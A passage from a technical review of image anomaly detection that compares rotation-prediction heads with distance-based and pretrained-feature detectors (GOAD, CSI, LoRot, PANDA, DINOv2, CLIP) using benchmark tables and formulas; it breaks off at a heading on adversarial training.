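The horse now scores −1.74 and the unfamiliar image 1.20. The plus sign in the written formula is probably a mistake, since a detector that added the two terms would be unlikely to reach the AUROCs that Hendrycks and colleagues report. They give the correct sign for a simpler detector, which uses only rotations and has no class head. Its anomaly score is the negative sum of the probabilities it assigns to the four correct angles.

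### Which anomalies the rotation head helps to find

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the two-headed network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on eight kinds of anomaly. Three are artificial: Gaussian noise, with pixel values drawn from a bell curve; Rademacher noise, in which every value is one of two extremes; and computer-drawn blobs with sharp edges. The other five are textures, house numbers from the SVHN dataset, scenes from Places365, scenes from LSUN, and objects from CIFAR-100.

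The table compares the network with the maximum-softmax baseline. The false-alarm columns show the share of normal images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Anomalies | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, rotation head | False alarms, baseline | False alarms, rotation head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3% | 99.0% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
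| Rademacher noise | 97.5% | 99.1% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Blobs | 94.6% | 98.9% | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.5% | 93.2% | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Mean | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

The AUROC rose for every kind of anomaly, but the false-alarm rate fell much more for some kinds than for others, which the overall averages don't show. For noise, blobs, textures and house numbers, the average false-alarm rate fell from 19.7% to 3.2%. For scenes and CIFAR-100 objects, it fell only from 43.8% to 37.3%, and for CIFAR-100 alone it barely changed.

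Noise and many textures have no right way up, so the rotation head can't predict their rotation better than chance, and the rotation loss is high. House numbers have a right way up, but training on animals and vehicles doesn't teach the network to recognise it. CIFAR-100 images are harder to detect because they include wolves, buses and pickup trucks, which stand on legs or wheels like the horses and trucks in CIFAR-10. The rotation head can probably recognise the orientation of many of these objects, so their rotation loss looks normal.

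With the rotation head, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose by 3.7 points while the false-alarm rate stayed almost the same. The AUROC depends on all the anomalies, whereas the false-alarm rate depends on the threshold needed to catch 95% of them, which is determined by the least suspicious ones. The rotation head evidently did little for those. It did more for the most suspicious images, as the area under the precision-recall curve, with anomalies as the target, rose from 54.1% to 67.7%. Inspecting only those images will therefore turn up more true anomalies, but catching nearly every unfamiliar object would still mean false alarms on about 45% of normal images.

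Hendrycks and colleagues state in their abstract that the method greatly helps with difficult anomalies close to the training data. Their multi-class results support this only weakly, and their one-class tests are better evidence. A detector with an AUROC of 87.2% misorders 12.8% of the pairs of normal and anomalous images. In the multi-class tests, the rotation head reduced the share of misordered pairs by 29% for CIFAR-100 and by 86% for house numbers.

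### Rotation and shift heads for a single normal class

A detector trained on one class doesn't need a class head, so Hendrycks and colleagues built one that predicts only transformations. They rotated each image by one of the four angles and then shifted it by 8 pixels in either direction, or not at all, along each axis. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Golan and El-Yaniv's network had a separate output for each of its 72 combinations, but this one has three heads, with four outputs for the rotation and three each for the vertical and horizontal shifts. The training program also mirrors images at random, as is usual in image recognition, but the network isn't trained to predict the mirroring.

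The main comparison was with a network that Hendrycks and colleagues call fully supervised. It uses outlier exposure, which means it learns from labeled examples to separate the normal class from stand-in anomalies. The stand-ins came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures, with everything in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 removed, so the network never trained on the classes that served as anomalies in the test. It trained with the focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to images the network still gets wrong.

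On CIFAR-10, the detector with rotation and shift heads reached a mean AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for the supervised network and 83.3% for a network that predicted only rotations. Its lead over the supervised network varied by class. With horses as the normal class, the detector scored 96.5% and the supervised network 87.9%, but with frogs the supervised network scored higher, at 93.3% compared with 90.9%.

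These are also near anomalies, yet the method does well on them and struggles with CIFAR-100 in the multi-class test. One reason may be the variety of the training images. A network that has learned to orient only horses has to apply horse features to a ship or a frog, while one trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles has more features to draw on and is more likely to have some that work on a new object. This would agree with the rule of Jézéquel and colleagues that the task should require features specific to the normal data. The two tests also compare the method with different baselines, since maximum softmax isn't available for a single class.

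Hendrycks and colleagues then combined transformation prediction with outlier exposure. They trained the network to recognise the transformations of normal images and to give all answers equal probability on the stand-in anomalies. They rotated and shifted the stand-ins like the normal images, so that the network couldn't identify them just because they were untransformed. The mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.1% to 95.6%, cutting ranking errors by more than half. For frogs, AUROC rose to 97.1%, above both the supervised network and transformation prediction alone.

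The improvement fits the Bayes' rule account of Bergman and Hoshen, but the conditions were favourable. CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the stand-ins had the same size and origin as the test anomalies. A user who doesn't know what anomalies to expect may not find such a good match.

### Larger photographs

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the one-class test on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. They cropped the images to 224 by 224 pixels and chose 30 classes, including acorn, airliner, banjo, forklift and volcano. Each class had 1,300 training images and 100 test images. ImageNet supplies only 50 test images per class, so the team collected the other 50. They trained a separate network for each class and treated the other 29 classes as anomalies.

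The larger images made it possible for the network to also learn to predict whether the program had resized an image, and to use self-attention, a type of layer that makes it easier to compare distant parts of a photograph.

| Detector | Mean AUROC over 30 classes |
|---|---|
| Supervised, with outlier exposure | 56.1% |
| Rotation | 65.3% |
| Rotation and shifts | 77.9% |
| Rotation, with self-attention | 81.6% |
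| Rotation and shifts, with self-attention | 84.8% |
| Rotation, shifts and resizing, with self-attention | 85.7% |

The auxiliary tasks account for only part of the gap between 56.1% and 85.7%. Self-attention raised the rotation detector's AUROC by 16.3 points, more than the 12.6 points from adding shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that a different network design, without any new task, could raise that AUROC from 65.3% to 77.5%. They list no supervised detector with self-attention, so the fairest comparison is between the plain rotation detector and the supervised one, which it beats by 9.2 points. They also don't explain why outlier exposure, which worked well on CIFAR-10, was barely better than chance on ImageNet.

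The choice of classes probably helped too. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided pairs with an obvious overlap, such as bee and honeycomb, so the detector had to distinguish classes as different as acorns and airliners, but never two kinds of nut. The photographs are realistic in size and detail, but the test is easier than the one Jézéquel and colleagues ran on similar bird species, where rotation prediction failed.

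### Two figures for the same older method

Some of the apparent progress on CIFAR-10 depends on how well the detector with 72 transformations works, and published figures for it differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a mean AUROC of 82.3%, slightly below the 83.3% of rotation prediction alone, which would mean that adding flips and shifts didn't help. The final version of Golan and El-Yaniv's paper gives 86.0%.

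The difference most likely comes from how the score is computed. The 86.0% depends on the Dirichlet step, and when Bergman and Hoshen removed that step they got 81.6%, less than a point from the disputed 82.3%. But this may not explain the whole difference, because the first version of Golan and El-Yaniv's paper reported 85.2% without the Dirichlet step, by averaging the probabilities of the correct transformations. If Hendrycks and colleagues also used the simple average, three tests of nearly the same method gave 81.6%, 82.3% and 85.2%, and the rest of the difference must come from details of the training.

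The detector with rotation and shift heads is 4.1 points ahead of the 86.0% figure and 7.8 points ahead of the 82.3% figure. Part of that lead may come from the difference in networks. Hendrycks and colleagues used 16 layers for this test and Golan and El-Yaniv used 10, and Golan and El-Yaniv noted that their own CIFAR-10 results improved with a larger network. The comparison with rotation prediction alone is cleaner because both detectors had the same network and training settings. The two shift heads added 6.8 points in that comparison, so extra transformations do seem to help.

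### Does the benefit come from training or from testing?

The reviewers of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know why the method works. One asked what was special about rotations and whether any auxiliary task would do as well. Another raised the score after the team's reply but still leaned towards rejection, because it remained unclear why predicting rotations should help. The area chair wrote in the summary NeurIPS published that the main concern was the lack of a theoretical justification, but that empirical results often come before theory.

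A rotation head could improve detection in two ways. The rotation loss may reveal an anomaly when the detector rotates a new image, or training may have changed the shared features so that the class head is less confident on unfamiliar images. The results of Hendrycks and colleagues don't separate these two effects, because their score uses both heads. The difference matters in practice because a detector that needs only the class head can skip rotating each new image and processing the copies.

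Moon, Kim and Heo (2022), in *Tailoring Self-Supervision for Supervised Learning*, argue that rotating the whole image suits a network that learns without labels better than it suits a classifier, partly because a classifier seldom has to deal with upside-down objects. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 95.01% of test images. Its accuracy fell to 92.76% when they trained it to classify rotated images as well, and to 93.38% when the class head and rotation head learned from the same rotated image. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the class head only upright images, but every training image then has to pass through the network five times, once for its class and four times for its rotations.

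Moon and colleagues also object that whole-image rotation may teach a classifier little that is new. A network can often tell which way up a dog is from its head, which a classifier already uses to recognise dogs. They wanted a task that would also make the network learn about less obvious parts, such as a leg.

### Rotating only part of the image

Their solution, localizable rotation (LoRot), rotates only a square patch of the image. One version, LoRot-I, picks a patch of random size and position, no wider than half the image, and the network predicts its angle. The other, LoRot-E, divides the image into quarters and rotates one of them, and the network predicts both the quarter and the angle. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 labels. Four of them represent a rotation of 0 degrees, which leaves the image unchanged whichever quarter is picked, so the network can't tell these labels apart. Moon and colleagues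 keep all four to give more weight to original images.

Most of the picture stays intact, so one altered image can train both heads. The loss has the same form as before, with $\lambda = 0.1$. To check that the changes were mild, Moon and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary images and divided its accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on the originals. The ratio was 58% for whole-image rotation, 90% for LoRot-E and 94% for LoRot-I. They also mapped which parts of an image affected the LoRot prediction. The network's activity moved with the patch, for example to a head, a leg or a wheel.

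To detect out-of-distribution inputs, they scored each input by how far its class probabilities were from an even split, which requires no rotations. They compared LoRot with an ordinary classifier and with their own run of Hendrycks and colleagues' method, using the same type of network and training procedure. Each figure in the table is a mean AUROC over five runs.

| Anomalies | No auxiliary task | Rotation head | LoRot-I | LoRot-E |
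|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.6% | 96.1% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| LSUN, resized | 90.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| LSUN, corrected | 84.3% | 91.0% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| ImageNet, resized | 87.8% | 96.9% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 85.3% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 89.1% | 90.1% | 90.6% |

A separate team also tested the rotation head, using a different network, which makes their results a useful check. The rotation head again beat the ordinary classifier on every kind of anomaly. On CIFAR-100 the gain was 5.6 points, compared with the 3.7 points that Hendrycks and colleagues found.

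LoRot did even better on every collection except the house numbers, although its score uses only the class probabilities. Training on an auxiliary task can therefore make a classifier's confidence a better anomaly score, even without rotating the test images. On CIFAR-100, LoRot-E led the rotation head by only 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs, and LoRot-I led by 1.0 point, close to its standard deviation of 0.7.

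Moon and colleagues suggest that LoRot is weaker on house numbers because rotating a small patch of plain background changes nothing. That is hard to reconcile with LoRot's scoring method, which involves no rotation at test time. A simpler explanation is that LoRot's score leaves out the rotation loss, which seems to be most informative for anomalies like house numbers, judging by the large drop in false alarms in the earlier experiments.

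The rows marked "corrected" use versions of LSUN and ImageNet without the artifacts left by careless shrinking. A detector can mistake these artifacts for unfamiliar content, and every method in the table scored lower without them. The rotation head lost 6.3 points on LSUN and 5.1 on ImageNet. Golan and El-Yaniv's 95.7% on Tiny ImageNet may be too high for the same reason, since those photographs also had to be shrunk to CIFAR-10 size.

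LoRot needs much less computation than the rotation head. Training took 5 million passes of an image through the network, the same as for an ordinary classifier, compared with 25 million for the rotation head, and scoring a new image took half as long. LoRot can also improve a classifier when whole-image rotation no longer helps. Moon and colleagues tested this with supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. The mean AUROC over the six collections was 96.98% without an auxiliary task, 96.90% with whole-image rotation on separate copies, and 97.95% with LoRot-I. The absolute values are uncertain, because the published results that Moon and colleagues quote for the same contrastive method average only about 92%. But the three networks had the same training apart from the auxiliary task,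 and whole-image rotation brought no improvement.

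## The case for measuring distance between learned features instead

A detector that predicts transformations judges an image by how well the network recognises a rotation, flip or shift. Since 2020 several teams have argued that this ignores the most useful thing the network has learned, its features. A program can treat an image's features as coordinates and measure the distance between two images. On this view, an image is anomalous if it is far from the training images, whether or not the network recognises how it was transformed.

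### A centre for each transformation

Bergman and Hoshen kept Golan and El-Yaniv's network and 72 transformations but changed how the network chooses an answer. In their method, GOAD, the network $f$ maps every transformed image to a point. The average of these points over the training images gives each transformation $m$ a centre $c_m$, and an answer becomes less probable the further the point lies from its centre:

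$$P(m' \mid T_m(x)) = \frac{e^{-\|f(T_m(x)) - c_{m'}\|^2}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\|f(T_m(x)) - c_k\|^2}}.$$

The training loss compares each copy's distance from its own centre with its distance from the nearest wrong one:

$$L = \sum_i \max\Big(\|f(T_m(x_i)) - c_m\|^2 + s - \min_{m' \ne m}\|f(T_m(x_i)) - c_{m'}\|^2,\; 0\Big).$$

The loss reaches zero when the squared distance to the right centre is smaller than the squared distance to any other centre by at least the margin $s$. The copies of normal images then form tight, well-separated clusters.

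The probability formula still divides by a sum, so it has the same weakness as a softmax. Suppose there are four rotations, and a dog's squared distance is 1 from the correct centre and 9 from each of the others. For a cat, the distances are 20 and 28. Both animals get a probability of 99.9%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the distances, which is 8 in both cases. GOAD therefore adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to each exponential in the numerator and denominator. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the dog's probability stays at 99.9% and the cat's drops to 25%, the same as guessing at random among the four rotations. The anomaly score is the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities for the correct transformations.

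GOAD reached a mean AUROC of 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.1% on Fashion-MNIST. Golan and El-Yaniv's detector scored 2.2 and 0.6 points lower, or 6.6 and 14.3 points lower without its Dirichlet step. Bergman and Hoshen consider the comparison without the step the fair one because GOAD has no such step, but the step was part of Golan and El-Yaniv's original method.

Later tests were less favourable. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) compared GOAD with its rivals on CIFAR-10, using the same standard network, ResNet-18. GOAD scored 85.1%, below plain rotation prediction (88.4%) and rotation and shift heads (89.8%). *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) reports that the distance formula was "not necessary" on tabular data, since an ordinary classifier of transformations did about as well. GOAD also still relied partly on the softmax, because Bergman and Hoshen added a cross-entropy loss to keep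 training stable. The evidence that distances to centres are better by themselves is therefore weak.

### Rotated copies as different images

Tack and colleagues changed the features themselves, using contrastive learning without class labels, which places altered copies of one image close together and different images far apart. The standard method they started from, SimCLR, makes two copies of every image in a batch by cropping, mirroring and recolouring it. For a copy $x$ whose partner is $x_+$, the loss is

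$$L(x) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z(x), z(x_+))/\tau)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z(x), z(x'))/\tau)},$$

where $z$ is the feature vector and the sum runs over the partner and the copies of all other images in the batch. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. A smaller $\tau$ makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

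Earlier researchers had left rotation out of the alterations because features get worse when a network has to treat a rotated dog and an upright dog as the same thing. Tack and colleagues instead treated the rotated dog as a different image, to be pushed away like any other. They call an operation used this way a shifting transformation. It should move an image out of the normal data while keeping it meaningful and close to that data. The training then includes stand-in anomalies made from the normal images, so none have to be collected from outside.

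To choose the transformation, they trained plain SimCLR and measured how well it could tell transformed images from untouched ones. They call the resulting AUROC the transformation's "OOD-ness". The table compares OOD-ness with the mean AUROC for one-class detection on CIFAR-10, both when training treats the transformed copy as the same image and when it treats it as a different one. Plain SimCLR's mean AUROC is 87.9%.

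| Transformation | OOD-ness | Treated as the same image | Treated as a different image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Rearranged patches | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Square cut out | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

The two transformations with the highest OOD-ness hurt most when transformed copies were treated as the same image as the original, and helped most when they were treated as different images. The pattern is weaker among the other transformations, where noise and blur did better than cutting out a square despite their lower OOD-ness. Measuring OOD-ness requires no real anomalies, so it is more useful in practice than a rule based on test results.

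CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances", also keeps a layer that predicts the rotation, and adds its cross-entropy loss to the contrastive loss with equal weight. The detector then uses both parts. Its contrastive score for a single image is

$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m\, \mathrm{sim}(z(x_m), z(x)) \cdot \|z(x)\|,$$

the similarity to the closest training image multiplied by the length of the feature vector. Tack and colleagues found that contrastive training tends to make this vector longer for normal images. CSI computes the score for all four rotations of the image, each time comparing it with training images rotated by the same angle. It then adds the rotation layer's raw output for each correct angle, the number that would normally go into the softmax. Weights keep any one rotation from dominating the sum.

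In an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, they trained the network with different losses:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain SimCLR | 87.9% |
| Rotation prediction only | 88.6% |
| SimCLR with rotated copies as different images | 91.6% |
| Rotated copies as different images, with rotation prediction | 94.3% |

CSI also compared different scores on the same fully trained network. The contrastive score over all rotations gave an AUROC of 93.3%, the rotation layer alone gave 93.8%, and their sum gave 94.3%. This counts against the view that distance is the better score, because the rotation layer did slightly better on identical features. The large gain came from training, which raised the rotation layer's AUROC from 88.6% to 93.8%. CSI's rotation score also avoids Bergman and Hoshen's objection to the softmax, because it uses the raw output, which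 preserves the overall size of the response.

CSI scored 89.6% on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, compared with 79.8% for rotation and shift heads. On the 30 ImageNet classes, it scored 91.6%, compared with 85.7% for Hendrycks and colleagues. CSI also did much better than rotation prediction when Tack and colleagues trained on several classes without using the labels. With all of CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, CSI scored 89.2% and rotation prediction 79.0%. With the 30 ImageNet classes as normal data and Places365 scenes as anomalies, CSI scored 78.3%, while rotation prediction was barely above chance at 52.6%.

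Classification accuracy is a poor guide to which features will detect anomalies well. CSI's features are better than SimCLR's for detection, but a simple classifier trained on features learned from unlabelled CIFAR-10 was right on 90.19% of images with CSI and 90.48% with SimCLR.

### Learning first and detecting afterwards

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, separated the two jobs completely. In their first stage, a network learns features from the normal images by predicting rotations or by contrastive learning. They then discard the output layer and fit an older, simpler one-class detector to the features. One choice is a one-class SVM. The other is kernel density estimation (KDE), which rates an image by how many training images lie near it. With a bell-shaped kernel, the normality score is proportional to

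$$\sum_i \exp\big(-\gamma\,\|f(x) - f(x_i)\|^2\big).$$

Every training image $x_i$ contributes to the sum, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly its contribution fades with distance.

The argument for measuring distance between learned features is that the rotation layer learns to tell angles apart, which isn't the same as telling normal images from anomalies. As it specialises in angles, its output may become less informative about anything else. To test this, researchers trained a network to predict rotations and scored its features in two ways. They averaged the results across collections, weighting each by its number of classes.

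| Normal data | Rotation layer | KDE on the same network's features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4% | 94.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 86.1% | 86.4% |
| Faces without glasses | 51.4% | 77.4% |
| Weighted mean | 83.1% | 86.6% |

The case for measuring distance is clearest with the face images, where the anomalies are faces with glasses. Their rotation is as easy to predict as that of faces without glasses, so the rotation layer detects them no better than chance. But the features contain some information about glasses, which KDE can use.

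The case is weaker on the other datasets. Almost half of the gain in the mean comes from Fashion-MNIST, where the Dirichlet step had also made a large difference to Golan and El-Yaniv's detector. The rotation layer in this comparison had no Dirichlet step, so part of KDE's advantage may come from comparing an image's responses with those typical of normal images, which the Dirichlet step also does.

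Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) found in *PANDA* that a simple feature distance did slightly worse than predicting transformations. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations and shifts and measured each image's distance from its nearest normal neighbours. Averaged over all 36 transformations, this distance scored 88.7%, while the transformation predictions of their own version of the detector scored 89.7%. A more elaborate distance, which also compared copies with different transformations, reached 89.8%.

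Sohn and colleagues improved the rotation features by adding a few layers, called a projection head, between the features and the rotation output. Most of the specialisation in predicting angles happens in these layers, and the detector uses the features from before them. The weighted mean rose to 88.2%, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 91.3%, slightly above the 90.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues achieved with rotation and shift heads. Each test image also passes through the network once instead of 36 times.

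Ordinary contrastive learning did worse than rotation prediction, averaging 86.9%. Its loss pushes all different images apart, even two photographs of dogs, and tends to spread them evenly over a sphere. An anomaly can then fall almost anywhere on the sphere and still be close to a normal image. Sohn and colleagues reduced the problem by using small batches and treating rotated copies as separate images, an idea Tack and colleagues developed at the same time. These changes raised the mean to 89.9%. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 92.5%, or 93.7% when they also used mirrored copies.

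Neither team got rid of rotations entirely. Sohn and colleagues removed them from scoring, but their best features depended on training with rotated copies.

### Features learned from other people's photographs

The stronger challenge uses features that someone has already trained on a large outside collection. Reiss and colleagues began with a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and left it unchanged. Their anomaly score is the average distance to the $k$ nearest normal images:

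$$A(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_i \in N_k(x)} \|\psi(x) - \psi(x_i)\|,$$

where $\psi$ gives the features and $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours. In most of their tests, $k$ was 2. Without any further training, this method scored 92.5% on CIFAR-10.

Their full method, PANDA, then adapts the network to the normal images by pulling their features towards a fixed centre $c$, with the loss $\sum_i \|\psi(x_i) - c\|^2$. The danger is collapse. The network can bring this loss to zero by mapping every possible image to $c$, which makes anomalies impossible to detect. One remedy is to stop training early. Another is to add a penalty,

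$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j(\theta_j - \theta_j^*)^2,$$

for moving each weight from its original value $\theta_j$ to a new value $\theta_j^*$. $F_j$ is large for weights that matter a lot to the ImageNet task, so these stay almost fixed.

| Normal data | Rotation and shift heads | ImageNet features, unchanged | ImageNet features, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
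| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 80.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 86.0% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Objects seen from the air | 73.3% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Bird species | 64.4% | 95.3% | not tested |
| Flower species | 65.9% | 94.1% | not tested |

The gap is widest for birds and flowers, which have only about 30 and 10 training images per normal class, respectively. A network trained from scratch can't learn much from ten images, but a pretrained network uses them only as reference points.

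When Reiss and colleagues combined the approaches by starting a transformation predictor from the ImageNet network, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. It fell because the detector relies on predicting rotations more accurately for normal images than for anomalies, and that gap shrank from 42.4 points to 31.0. Accuracy on normal images changed little, from 94.0% to 92.3%, but on anomalies it rose from 51.6% to 61.3%.

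Their example is a network trained on deer and tested on horses. If the network uses antlers to determine which way is up, it will make more errors on horses, and those errors help detect them. A pretrained network can also use the position of the sky, which works for both animals. This fits the rule of Jézéquel and colleagues that a task should need features specific to the normal class. It is also a serious long-term problem for the rotation signal, because rotation error may become less informative as general-purpose features improve, while distance-based detectors can benefit from the improvement.

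More recent detectors replace the ImageNet classifier with larger models, such as CLIP, trained on images and their captions, or DINOv2, trained on images without labels. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure for DINOv2. The frozen network divides each normal image into small patches and stores the feature vector of every patch in a memory bank $\mathcal{M}$. For each patch $p$ of a new image, the detector finds the closest stored one:

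$$d(p) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}}\, \big(1 - \cos(p, q)\big).$$

This gives a map of which parts of the image are unusual, and a few normal images are enough to fill the memory bank.

Zhang and colleagues compared DINOv2 and CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design. DINOv2 with a simple classifier on top did better on all groups of anomalies. CLIP did much better on far anomalies but had mixed results on near ones.

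### Whether the outside data already contains the anomalies

One objection is that a pretrained network may have learned about the supposed anomalies in advance. ImageNet contains labelled images of many dog breeds and several kinds of cat. If a detector built on it separates cats from dogs, it is using a distinction it learned from those labels, so the test is little evidence of how well it would detect an object nobody has photographed. Tack and colleagues excluded methods that use outside anomalies from their comparison, and warn that assuming specific knowledge about anomalies can bias a detector. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) studies the overlap as a separate problem and calls anomalies that resemble the pretraining data "PT-OOD".

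Sohn and colleagues also tested ImageNet features, which did particularly well relative to autoencoder features on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, the cats and dogs, and the faces. They attribute this to ImageNet classes that closely resemble the ones in these datasets. Their ImageNet features scored only 80.0% on CIFAR-10 and 74.6% on cats and dogs, far below the 92.5% and 96.0% that Reiss and colleagues report. Differences in the network and in image preparation may explain this, but the advantage of pretrained features evidently depends on such details.

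Reiss and colleagues reply that their features also work on images quite unlike those in ImageNet. On microscope images of white blood cells, their features scored 87.4%, compared with 57.7% for rotation and shift heads. Rotation prediction is at a disadvantage here because a blood cell has no right way up. But a one-class SVM, which doesn't depend on orientation, scored only 75.4%, so the ImageNet features seem to help even with kinds of images that ImageNet doesn't contain.

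Fashion-MNIST is a better test of the two approaches because its small grey pictures look little like ImageNet photographs but still have a right way up. On this dataset, the adapted ImageNet features scored 95.6%, while Sohn and colleagues' rotation features with KDE scored 95.8% without any outside data. Much of the pretrained features' large lead on animal photographs may therefore come from pretraining on pictures of animals.

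How much this overlap matters depends on the detector's purpose. Someone who wants to keep stray photographs out of a collection has no reason to avoid using ImageNet, and Reiss and colleagues consider detection without outside data to be of "mostly pure academic interest". The overlap matters more to someone who relies on a benchmark to predict how a detector will handle truly new inputs. Overlap is also hard to rule out for CLIP, because OpenAI hasn't published its training images.

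### Rotation prediction in a common benchmark

Most of these comparisons come from teams testing their own methods. Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods under the same rules, with several labelled classes as the normal data. The table shows the AUROC for Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation head and for three methods that only change how a score is computed from an ordinary classifier. The nearest-neighbour method measures distance in the classifier's features, and ASH removes most of the network's internal activity before computing a score.

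| Training data and anomalies | Maximum softmax | Rotation head | Nearest neighbours | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 92.7% | 90.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near | 83.3% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, far | 90.1% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, near | 76.0% | 76.5% | 71.1% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, far | 85.2% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 95.7% |

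On CIFAR-10, the rotation head detected near anomalies better than any other method that trains without stand-in anomalies. Outlier exposure, which trains with them, reached 94.8%. On far anomalies, the rotation head beat the best rescoring method by about 3 points. But on CIFAR-100, it scored 76.4% on near anomalies, below maximum softmax at 80.3%. On ImageNet, the rotation head beat maximum softmax on far anomalies by 2.4 to 4.8 points, but ASH did better.

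As in the multi-class tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, the variety of the training data may be part of the reason, since it gives the network more cues that also work on unfamiliar objects. How the networks were trained may matter too. For the 1,000-class test, Zhang and colleagues used published networks where they could and otherwise trained a finished classifier for 30 more rounds. They suggest that more complicated training methods may need larger models or more time.

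Measuring distance doesn't always work best either. With 1,000 classes, nearest neighbours scored 5.4 points lower than the rotation head on near anomalies, and also scored lower than maximum softmax. The features came from an ordinary classifier, so the result doesn't contradict the success of DINOv2, but it does show that how well distance works depends on the features.

CSI also did worse here than in the paper that introduced it. On CIFAR-10 it scored 89.5% on near anomalies, and its classification accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was only 61.6%, compared with 77.3%. Zhang and colleagues couldn't run it on ImageNet with the computers they had.

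Neither approach has a clear advantage in speed. In timings on batches of 200 ImageNet photographs, the rotation head, ASH and nearest neighbours were among the methods that could take orders of magnitude longer than maximum softmax. A rotation head has to process rotated copies of every image, and a nearest-neighbour detector has to store the features of the training images and search through them.

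### The leading detectors of 2025 and 2026

The leading methods for one-class detection now build on pretrained models. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) describes GeneralAD, which uses DINOv2, as the best earlier detector for a single normal class. In the paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, GeneralAD came second to the paper's new method, which trains two smaller networks to imitate a larger one.

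*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the best results on the 1,000-class ImageNet benchmark with the Swin-T network. Its method had an average false-positive rate of 39.2%, compared with 57.9% for maximum softmax. The methods it is compared with also rescore a trained classifier, and none of them predicts transformations. Near anomalies are still difficult, with a false-positive rate of 70.0% on the hardest dataset.

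*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, which can compare an image with written descriptions of what it might show. With the CIFAR-10 classes as normal data, the CLIP detector's AUROC was 100% on handwritten digits and 91.8% on CIFAR-100. The rotation head scored a similar 92.7% on near anomalies, although that figure also covers Tiny ImageNet, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. A small network trained on 50,000 tiny pictures can therefore come close to a detector built on a far larger model, at least on CIFAR-10. But with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the CLIP detector scored 84.2%, well above the rotation head's average of 76.4% on near anomalies.

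Distances also work on data that can't be rotated, such as text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) detects unfamiliar texts with a learned version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average, adjusting for how much normal data varies in each direction. Earlier methods averaged the features of all the words in a text, which can hide an anomaly if unusual words cancel each other out. AP-OOD learns which words to weight more heavily. For a model that summarises news articles, it cut the average false-positive rate from 27.8% to 4.7%.

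None of these leading detectors relies on predicting transformations. Some detectors trained without outside data still use this task, including the one for which Sghaier, Amayri and Bouguila developed new normality scores in 2025.

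## The case for rotation prediction during adversarial training

Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding a rotation-prediction head during adversarial training also made a classifier more resistant to attacks, even though the classifier doesn't use that head to classify images.

### Attacking and training with two losses

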